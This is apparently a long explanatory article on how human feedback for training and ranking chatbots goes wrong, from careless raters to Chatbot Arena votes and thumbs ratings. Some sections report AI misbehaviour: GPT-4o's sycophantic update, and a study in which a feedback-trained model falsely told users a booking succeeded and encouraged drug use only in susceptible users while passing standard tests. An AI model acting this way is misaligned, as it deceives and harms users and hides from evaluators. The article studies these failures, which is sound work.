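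Some limits have been much shorter, and a bonus can't make up for time that annotators don't have. Google's raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to documents described in an earlier Bloomberg report and relayed by OSnews. Raters without special expertise assessed subjects from medication doses to state laws. Evaluators in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues also had a three-minute limit, and they missed many errors.

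Pay for similar work varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, based on job advertisements open to US residents on 4 December 2026, found that the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Rates in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. The advertised rates leave out unpaid time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists unpaid time spent training and waiting for work, and unclear evaluation metrics, among their problems. Workers who don't know what the company measures can't respond to an incentive based on it.

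High pay can motivate care because workers have more to lose if they are dismissed, but only if the job is likely to last. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a former content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, who took a well-paid project at Mercor, a seller of training data that reports about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week. Katya had to install monitoring software. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Workers who expect a project to end this way have less reason to protect a reputation for careful work.

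### Spoiled work

Checks on annotators' work can fail on large projects. Futurism reports that, according to internal documents obtained by Inc., supposed experts on a Scale AI project to train Google's systems submitted gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT models between March 2023 and April 2024. In many cases they still got paid.

For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies. The contractor said they either picked outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted that it mattered because hundreds of other people were rating too.

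If such people are rare, the doubt is reasonable. A random choice adds noise, while a deliberately wrong one cancels out a careful rater's choice. Suppose careful raters choose the better answer 80% of the time. If a tenth of raters choose at random, the better answer's overall share falls to 77%. If a tenth always do the opposite of what a careful rater would do, it falls to 74%. The better answer still wins by a wide margin in both cases. But we can't tell from one interview how common either behaviour is.

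### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can now save effort by giving the task to a chatbot instead of guessing. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often this happened. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize research abstracts. Using keystroke data and a program that detected machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Chatbots are unusually well suited to summarizing, and the researchers did not assume the figure would hold for other tasks.

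The more recent evidence comes from people's reports and includes no comparable estimate for today's paid raters. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, and 44% had noticed language model use in text they collected from crowd workers. This is the share of researchers who noticed any use, so it doesn't measure how many workers used language models. Almost all of those who noticed had expected the problem, but half had been unsure what precautions to take.

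Cox found that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts forbid this and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

Researchers and companies look for much the same signs that an annotator has used AI. The researchers in the survey relied mostly on distinctive style and unusually fast completion. The OpenAI contractors who review other people's work look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and very quick answers. Under an internal document, they may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern without telling the annotator which signs revealed the AI use.

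Most of these signs require text. A rater who only clicks on the better of two answers leaves none, and can easily wait a few minutes before clicking. The usual checks on effort don't help much either:

| What the annotator does | Easy golden questions | Repeated pairs | Agreement with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | Usually fails | Usually fails | Low |
| Always picks the longer answer | Depends on the questions | Passes | High if others favour length |
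| Deliberately picks the worse answer | Fails | Passes | Low |
| Asks a capable chatbot | Usually passes | Usually passes | Often high |

Annotators may score higher if they ask a chatbot for the answers. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers recruited 165 crowd workers to label texts from 14 published studies. They disabled copying and pasting and added several checks for bots. The crowd workers still agreed less with the other human annotators than language models did. A company that pays annotators more for agreeing with each other could therefore pay more to someone who breaks the rules by using a chatbot than to someone who does the work.

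The company then records a machine's opinions as human ones. If many annotators use the same chatbot, their agreement looks like independent confirmation. The same happens when annotators copy the same pre-annotation, but in that case the developer at least knows which suggestion they saw.

### AI judges and written rubrics

A company could instead run the chatbot itself, for much less money, and record the judgments as a machine's. An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person. It doesn't get tired or lose income by reading to the end, so the company doesn't have to design a contract to get it to read.

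The evidence favours using language models for simple labelling. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which models matched or surpassed crowd workers, but notes that most of the tasks involved assigning labels rather than complex judgment. In *Observational Equivalence*, models agreed with people less on tasks where people agreed less with each other. A model therefore doesn't settle an ambiguous question, and it may hide the ambiguity by giving the same answer every time.

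An AI judge can also learn to favour polish over accuracy if its developer trained it on comparisons by raters who rarely checked facts. As with a reward model, testing the judge against human ratings may not reveal this preference, because the test counts the judge as wrong when it catches an error that the raters missed.

Adding judgments from the same model helps less than adding people, because a majority vote can't remove mistakes that every copy of the model makes. The company still needs some careful human labels to find those mistakes, but it needs far fewer labels, so it can afford to pay for an hour on each instead of three minutes.

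Rubrics move the human effort to an earlier stage. A rubric is a written list of what a good answer to a particular request must contain, which an AI judge can apply. According to 科技迷M, demand for rubrics has grown because chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. They were more reliable at programming, because a computer can test whether code runs. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write comparable standards for other kinds of work. On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote sample requests, ideal answers and detailed criteria, and each task took several hours.

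Effort spent writing a rubric influences more of the training than effort spent on a comparison, because the judge can apply one rubric to every answer the chatbot produces during training. A rubric can also score accuracy separately and give it a fixed weight, so that its influence doesn't depend on how closely each rater looked.

But writers who want to save effort will list the criteria that come to mind first and are easiest to state. Anything they leave out has no effect on the score, however many answers the judge reads. Training then rewards the chatbot only for the measured part of the job, as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker. A person comparing two answers might notice an unexpected fault, such as a correct reply that frightens a patient needlessly, but a judge that keeps strictly to the list would not count it.

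Companies also can't see how hard their rubric writers work. On Katya's project, other workers reviewed the results. Golden questions are harder to use here because a company can't easily hide a test among tasks that each take hours and have no single correct answer.

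## Visitors who vote on a public chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a request and get answers from two anonymous chatbots side by side. Visitors are unpaid, and their votes are among the most closely watched judgments of chatbots. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how voting worked in 2023 and 2024. After reading the answers, and continuing the conversation if they wished, visitors pressed one of four buttons to choose A, choose B, declare a tie or reject both answers as bad. The site revealed the chatbots' names only after the vote. It fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and publishes a ranking.

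Visitors gain almost nothing from voting accurately, so both theories of limited effort predict that they will do little checking. But visitors can leave without voting, so they have less reason than paid raters to judge answers they haven't read. By June 2026, the site had collected 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although some conversations may not have offered a vote. Visitors also ask their own questions, so they may know better than paid raters what a good answer needs.

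The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard and that the company's paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year at its current rate. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026. Arena now also measures factual accuracy and the abilities of AI agents, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

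### Votes cast at random

Google's chief scientist once cited a high place on the leaderboard as proof of a new model's success. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) give this example of the ranking's influence in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, then simulate how careless visitors could affect the ranking. They took about 55,000 published votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, replaced some of the votes with random ones, and tracked three arbitrarily chosen models.

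| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

In a simulation with 10% random votes, one of the three models examined rose five places, another fell five and the third did not move. Random votes, like random choices by paid raters, favour no model, so they mainly reorder models that have close scores and few votes. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons. By October 2024, the site had collected about 2 million votes, 35 times as many as the simulation used, so the same share of random votes would probably have moved models less on the real leaderboard.

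Votes cast to help a particular model do more damage. Zhao and colleagues tested this with three models, and each rose by at least four places when they deliberately gave it 10% of the votes. They also showed that a program could get past the site's bot defences and vote. The program voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the results.

The 10% in these simulations is an assumption. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had no way of estimating the true share of careless votes. Careless votes are hard to find because they look like ordinary disagreement. In a separate test, four computer science students with unlimited time judged chatbots' answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, considering five qualities that included reasoning and writing style. Their agreement ranged from −12 to 27 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect.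 A site that threw out votes for disagreeing with other people's would therefore lose many careful ones.

Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each visitor's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, since people who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This works only for people who vote often, and the votes Chen and colleagues obtained average fewer than four per visitor.

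### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Because trying every possible set would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly.

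| Ranking | What decided each contest | Contests removed to change first place | Share of all contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Final scores | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | An AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors' votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench | Expert annotators | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

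Removing two votes from the Chatbot Arena data moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. It had lost both votes, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets count for more under the Bradley-Terry formula because a vote affects a model's score in proportion to how unexpected the result was. A loss in a contest that the model had a 95% chance of winning counts almost twice as much as a loss to an equally rated model.

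The visitors may have clicked carelessly, or the weaker models may have given the better answers those times. An AI judge labeled both votes as unlike what most users would prefer, but they weren't necessarily mistakes.

The basketball results also show that a fragile first place is not a sign of careless judges. The basketball ranking involves no voters, yet removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changes the top team. Huang and colleagues searched for the removals most likely to change first place, and removing two Chatbot Arena votes at random would almost never do so. Their result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly level, so a company that advertises first place may be claiming a lead too small for the votes to establish. They suggest asking voters how confident they are and filtering out requests that don't help to tell models apart. MT-bench, the most robust of the chatbot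 rankings they tested, uses 80 carefully designed questions, though it also compares only six models.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues investigated whether visitors' standards change. People often complain that a chatbot has got worse, but this could be because the developer changed it or because people now expect more. To separate these explanations, the researchers studied 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same. The models were either dated versions that developers offer as fixed or models that anyone can download.

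Their model of a vote includes an acceptance threshold, r. If q_A and q_B are the qualities of the two answers as the visitor perceives them, then

the visitor votes "both are bad" if max(q_A, q_B) < r,

and otherwise prefers the better answer. The first verdict is absolute, because it depends on a standard in the visitor's mind. Choosing between A and B is relative, because both answers are on the screen.

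Chen and colleagues measured how votes on the same pair changed over time. The monthly changes are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Average | Monthly change, May 2023 to August 2024 | Monthly change, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share when one answer wins | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

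Visitors rejected both answers more often over time, but those who chose one were as likely as before to pick the stronger model. Most pairs of models were on the site for only a few months, so the trend combines many short, overlapping records. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

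A small change in the threshold could have this effect. If the quality of the better answer is normally distributed across requests, raising the threshold by about 0.29 standard deviations would increase the rejected share from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The researchers adjusted for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length, since visitors might have started asking harder questions, which would make the same models do worse. The rise was still 1.57 points a month, and on easy questions in English it was 1.30. It also appeared while the site's design stayed the same. However, the data did not include the text of the requests, so the researchers could not compare verdicts on identical questions.

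The pool of visitors changed, and individual visitors also became harsher. The share rose by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 visitors whose votes spanned at least a month, and by 2.30 when the same visitor judged the same pair more than a month apart. "Visitor" here means an internet address, which several people may use.

Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived. On the same pair, a visitor's first vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they arrived. Visitors did not vote more harshly right after seeing a strong model, so their standards seem to rise over many encounters, including ones outside the site. Chen and colleagues did not record which other AI systems people had used, so experience with better AI is the likely but unconfirmed explanation.

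This change doesn't show in the site's overall figures because the models were improving at the same time. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of all votes in August 2024, compared with 19.4% in May 2023.

### Were visitors becoming careless?

If visitors had increasingly picked A or B at random, the stronger model's share would have fallen towards one half. In 2024 it showed no trend, with a margin of error of 1.9 points over the 7.4 months. A fall of 1.9 points would mean that about 12% of these votes had changed from careful to random, so the data allow for a modest increase in careless choices but not a large one.

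Random clicking on all four buttons can't explain the harsher verdicts either. Visitors who click at random would choose "both are bad" a quarter of the time, so more than half of all visitors would have had to switch to random clicking to produce that year's rise of about 14 points. The stronger model's share would then have fallen by far more than 1.9 points.

The evidence is weaker against the possibility that some visitors may have pressed "both are bad" to avoid reading two long answers. That would leave the stronger model's share of the remaining votes unchanged. It would take votes from ties as well as from choices between the models, so ties should have fallen by about 0.4 points a month. They hardly changed, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of that size.

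Visitors may also have put in more effort over time, reading more closely and finding more faults. The votes can't show whether they did this or raised their thresholds, and Chen and colleagues count both as becoming pickier. But closer reading would probably have helped visitors identify the stronger model more often, which did not happen in 2024, so a higher threshold seems the better explanation.

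A moving threshold matters for training because developers sometimes collect absolute judgments, such as whether an answer is acceptable. People would be more likely to reject the same answer in 2024 than in 2023. A developer who pools labels from both years mixes two standards, and may underrate a kind of answer that is common in the later data. Comparisons between answers are much less affected.

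### Using unchanged models as a reference

Chen and colleagues propose measuring the shift on unchanged models and subtracting it from the results for other models. Suppose the rejection rate for a company's chatbot rises from 10% to 20% in six months, while the rate for unchanged models rises from 15% to 22%. Seven of the chatbot's ten percentage points then reflect a general shift, and only the other three need an explanation specific to the chatbot.

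They tested this on 18 unchanged models with many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift using only pairs without that model, then subtracted it. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points, and three models still had a significant rise.

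The correction removes anything that affects all models alike, including harder questions, so it works even if visitors' standards are not the cause. It works less well if some kinds of question become harder only for certain models. Showing people the same saved answers at intervals would be a stricter test, because the requests would also stay the same.

A developer may not always want to remove the shift. If people now need better answers than they did a year ago, their dissatisfaction is real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the raw and the corrected figures. They also suggest asking separately which answer in each pair is better and whether each is acceptable. A company that tracks thumbs-down ratings of an unchanged product could use the same kind of reference before deciding something is broken.

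### Adjusting for length, formatting and tone

Reference models correct for a standard that moves over time, but not for a lasting preference for answers that look good. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group that then ran the site tried to separate style from substance. It added the style of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length alone, the formula becomes

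P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γd))),

where s_A and s_B are the models' adjusted scores and γ measures the effect of length. The relative difference in length, d, is (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), rescaled so that different features are comparable. Before rescaling, d is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time against an answer from an equally strong model. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

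Adjusting for all four features changed some ranks considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Grok-2 mini fell 12 places, more than any model moved in the simulation with 10% random votes. More votes would not have corrected its original rank, because voters shared the preference.

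Voters can see an answer's length without reading it, so one would expect this pattern if many of them were saving effort. But LMSYS acknowledges that an answer that works through a problem step by step is both longer and more likely to be right. The group therefore planned randomized trials. If voters preferred an answer after someone had padded it without adding information, greater usefulness could not explain the preference.

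The adjustment also can't make up for voters' lack of attention. In the earlier example of raters who checked polish thoroughly and accuracy only a little, it would cut the weight of polish from 0.8 to zero and leave accuracy at 0.5. The ranking would then favour accurate answers but give no credit for polish, which those raters valued. Any preference for a confident tone would also remain, because tone is not one of the four features.

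LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, extends the method to emojis and tone. An AI model classified the tone of each chatbot's replies from "very negative" to "very positive". Emojis had almost no effect, with a coefficient of −0.004, while length still had a coefficient of 0.238. Tone mattered somewhat. Without any adjustment, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". These figures don't isolate the effect of tone, because cheerful chatbots may also be better in other ways.

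After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

### Choosing the version that wins votes

Developers can adapt their models to what voters notice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

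Choosing the highest score exaggerates a model's quality even if voters are unbiased. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in style, the company will also tend to choose the one whose length and tone appeal to voters.

Companies can also train on the requests and votes they receive from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of a model's training data that came from the site from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They see this as evidence that developers can fit a model to the leaderboard without improving it in general. Training on real requests may also teach a model something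 useful about what people ask, however.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The researchers recommend that the site publish the score of every version a company tests and limit each company to about three private versions at a time.

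## Chat users who click thumbs up or say nothing

Chatbot Arena asks visitors to compare two answers. Users of an ordinary chatbot see one answer, usually in the middle of a task, and can click thumbs up, click thumbs down, or do neither. Developers use these ratings to compare versions of a chatbot and sometimes to train it. OpenAI did both with a GPT-4o update that it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

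### The GPT-4o update

The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI explained what happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and later at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

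| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update to ChatGPT users |
| 25–27 April | Monitored early use, including user feedback, and concluded that the behaviour was not acceptable |
| 27 April, late evening | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| 28 April | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Published the first explanation |
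| 2 May | Published the second |

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's standard tests gave good results before the release, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' positive response more weight than the testers' doubts and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

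OpenAI first promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users adjust the chatbot's personality. In the second account, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and tell users about known limitations.

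### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests found and how the released model behaved, but it has only inferred the cause. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says each change may have contributed.

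Neither account reports results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed. The first account also describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of training, so the ratings themselves may not have been new.

A simple calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately could have this effect. Suppose flattery lowers the primary signal by 1 point and raises a newly added signal by 2. If the new signals have a total weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, flattery changes the combined reward by

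2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

Training discourages flattery as long as w is below one third. If a developer tests three such signals separately, each with a weight of 12%, flattery loses 0.64 points in each test. When the developer uses all three together, their combined weight w is 36% and flattery gains 0.08 points.

### How many people click

Most answers get no rating. A click takes about a second but brings the user almost no direct benefit. It also contains little information, since a thumbs-down could refer to a false statement, an irritating tone or a refusal.

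Researchers have published response rates for several systems. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) covers chatbots on Amazon's Echo speakers, where users could score a whole conversation. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers BlenderBot, a research chatbot. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the Love reaction, a heart that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a message by pressing and holding it.

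| System and year of data | Kind of rating | How often users gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Echo chatbots, 2017 | Score for the conversation | Fewer than half of conversations |
| BlenderBot, 2022 | Thumbs up or down | 4.8% of the chatbot's messages, 19% of conversations |
| Cider Chat, 2025 | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Meta AI, 2025 | Love reaction | About 0.1% of messages |

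The systems in the table differ too much to show a trend. People who try a research chatbot may be more willing to rate it than people at work, and a Love reaction takes more effort to find than a visible button. By Shannon's measure, a reaction that appears on 0.1% of messages provides at most about 0.011 bits of information per message. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

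Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. They looked for people who had given feedback, so the sample can't be used to estimate a response rate. Of those surveyed, 76% had used the thumbs buttons and 29% had written a comment. Daily users were more likely to have used the buttons, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written a comment. Among the 78 people who had given no feedback through ChatGPT, the most common reason was not knowing they could.

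### How honest ratings can mislead

If satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates, the average rating can be wrong even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot, each with 10,000 users. Version B is more flattering, and the people who like it are more eager to say so.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 6,000 |
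| Share of them who click | 2% | 4% |
| Thumbs up | 140 | 240 |
| Dissatisfied users | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of them who click | 2% | 2% |
| Thumbs down | 60 | 80 |
| Thumbs up as a share of ratings | 70% | 75% |

Version B gets the better rating although it satisfies fewer people. If s is the share of users who are satisfied, and r₊ and r₋ are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, then

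share of ratings that are positive = s × r₊ / (s × r₊ + (1 − s) × r₋).

The developer sees the ratings but not the two response rates, and collecting more ratings does not reveal them. Assigning users to versions at random doesn't solve the problem, because users still decide whether to rate. The one warning sign is that version B received 320 ratings and version A only 200. To estimate s properly, the developer would have to survey a random sample of users and persuade most of them to answer. OpenAI's accounts give no response rates, so nobody outside the company can tell whether unequal response rates distorted its A/B test.

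Response rates also vary with the subject. Han and colleagues found that Love reactions clustered in recommendations, personal writing and emotional conversations with the chatbot, and that people often used them to end a conversation warmly. A model trained on these reactions learns mostly from those kinds of exchanges.

### Why a quick rating favours agreement

Users notice immediately whether an answer is friendly, sounds confident and agrees with them, but they often can't tell whether it is correct. They may have asked because they didn't know the answer. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of verifying answers as one of four barriers that keep users from giving good feedback.

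Users have a reason to check an answer they plan to rely on, but they may click before they check. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT users could not change a rating after submitting it. If someone gives a thumbs-up to a confident answer that states the wrong tax deadline, and misses the deadline a month later, the thumbs-up stays in the data. The learned objective can then give accuracy less weight than users would, as it can with paid raters who judge polish more closely than accuracy.

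Criticism may be more reliable than praise. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), paid workers who reviewed users' ratings agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes. OpenAI likewise says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

People also approve of some conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, Claude confirmed stories of persecution, and in others it wrote complete messages to romantic partners, which a few users said they regretted sending. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations studied. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs up more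 often than average. Sharma and colleagues note that this could reflect a real wish to defer to the AI, so the ratings alone don't show that users overlooked the risk.

### Training on Love reactions

Meta's experiment makes a comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight they gave a reward model for Love reactions. They trained this reward model on a million messages, labeling those with a Love reaction positive and the rest negative, so an answer that a user liked but did not react to was labeled negative.

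Han and colleagues then assigned users of Meta's chatbot to the three versions at random.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a Love reaction. The version that gave these reactions the most weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to people who had not finished talking.

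The 28% increase raised the rate from 0.1% to about 0.128% of messages, which is only 28 more reactions per 100,000. The change in tone also affected people who never reacted.

The reward model predicted users' clicks very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, and Han and colleagues used a separate safety reward to counteract this. These results support OpenAI's inference that user ratings can push a chatbot towards pleasing people, although a heart probably expresses affection more than a thumbs-up does.

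### Simulated users who could be manipulated

Before either case became public, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how far such training could go (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used language models to play the users and rate the answers. In each round, they trained a small Llama model towards highly rated answers and away from low-rated ones.

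In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users described problems such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. When users rewarded approval, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

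Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy task susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, and responsible advice earns the reverse. Giving everyone responsible advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while adapting to each user earns 1. Training therefore favors treating the two groups differently, even though the gain is small.

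The usual safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and for toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language, often showed no change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on these tests.

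Williams and colleagues used simulated feedback, with no real people, and they call the feedback in one of their four tasks unrealistic. Milder forms of the problem later appeared in real products from OpenAI and Meta, but neither company reported that its chatbot had learned to single out susceptible users.

### Complaints and rephrased requests

Users also react in words, for example by repeating a request or pointing out a mistake. *Reading Between the Lines*, the study of Cider Chat, reports that the tone of users' next messages could be assessed in about 67% of conversations, while only 2% had a thumbs rating. But only about 0.2% of turns were extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive.

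*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 454 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in one public collection and 485 of the first 1,000 in another. In the first collection, conversations with feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for all conversations. This kind of data also contains no feedback from people who leave after one disappointing answer.

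A complaint can show which part of an answer was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants only "yes" or "no" to the question of whether water is wet. The chatbot says yes but adds a few words, and the user objects. The method measures how much the complaint changes the model's own probability for each word of the answer:

signal for a word = log P(word, given the request and the complaint) − log P(word, given the request alone).

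Each word gets a positive signal if it becomes more likely and a negative one if it becomes less likely. Training can then discourage the extra words without discouraging the "yes". The method depends on the model interpreting the complaint correctly, and it produces no signal when a user doesn't reply.

Complaints did not always help in earlier training experiments. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, researchers had a stronger model write new answers to replace those users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. The scores below come from training on one of the two collections, and higher is better.

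| Test and model | New answers written without the complaint | New answers written with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (short questions), Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench (short questions), Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench (longer, harder requests), Vicuna | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench (longer, harder requests), Mistral | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely. Feedback was also hard to find. In conversations that people had labelled in full, the automatic detector found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it selected contained none. In one collection, much of the praise was for complying with attempts to get harmful answers.

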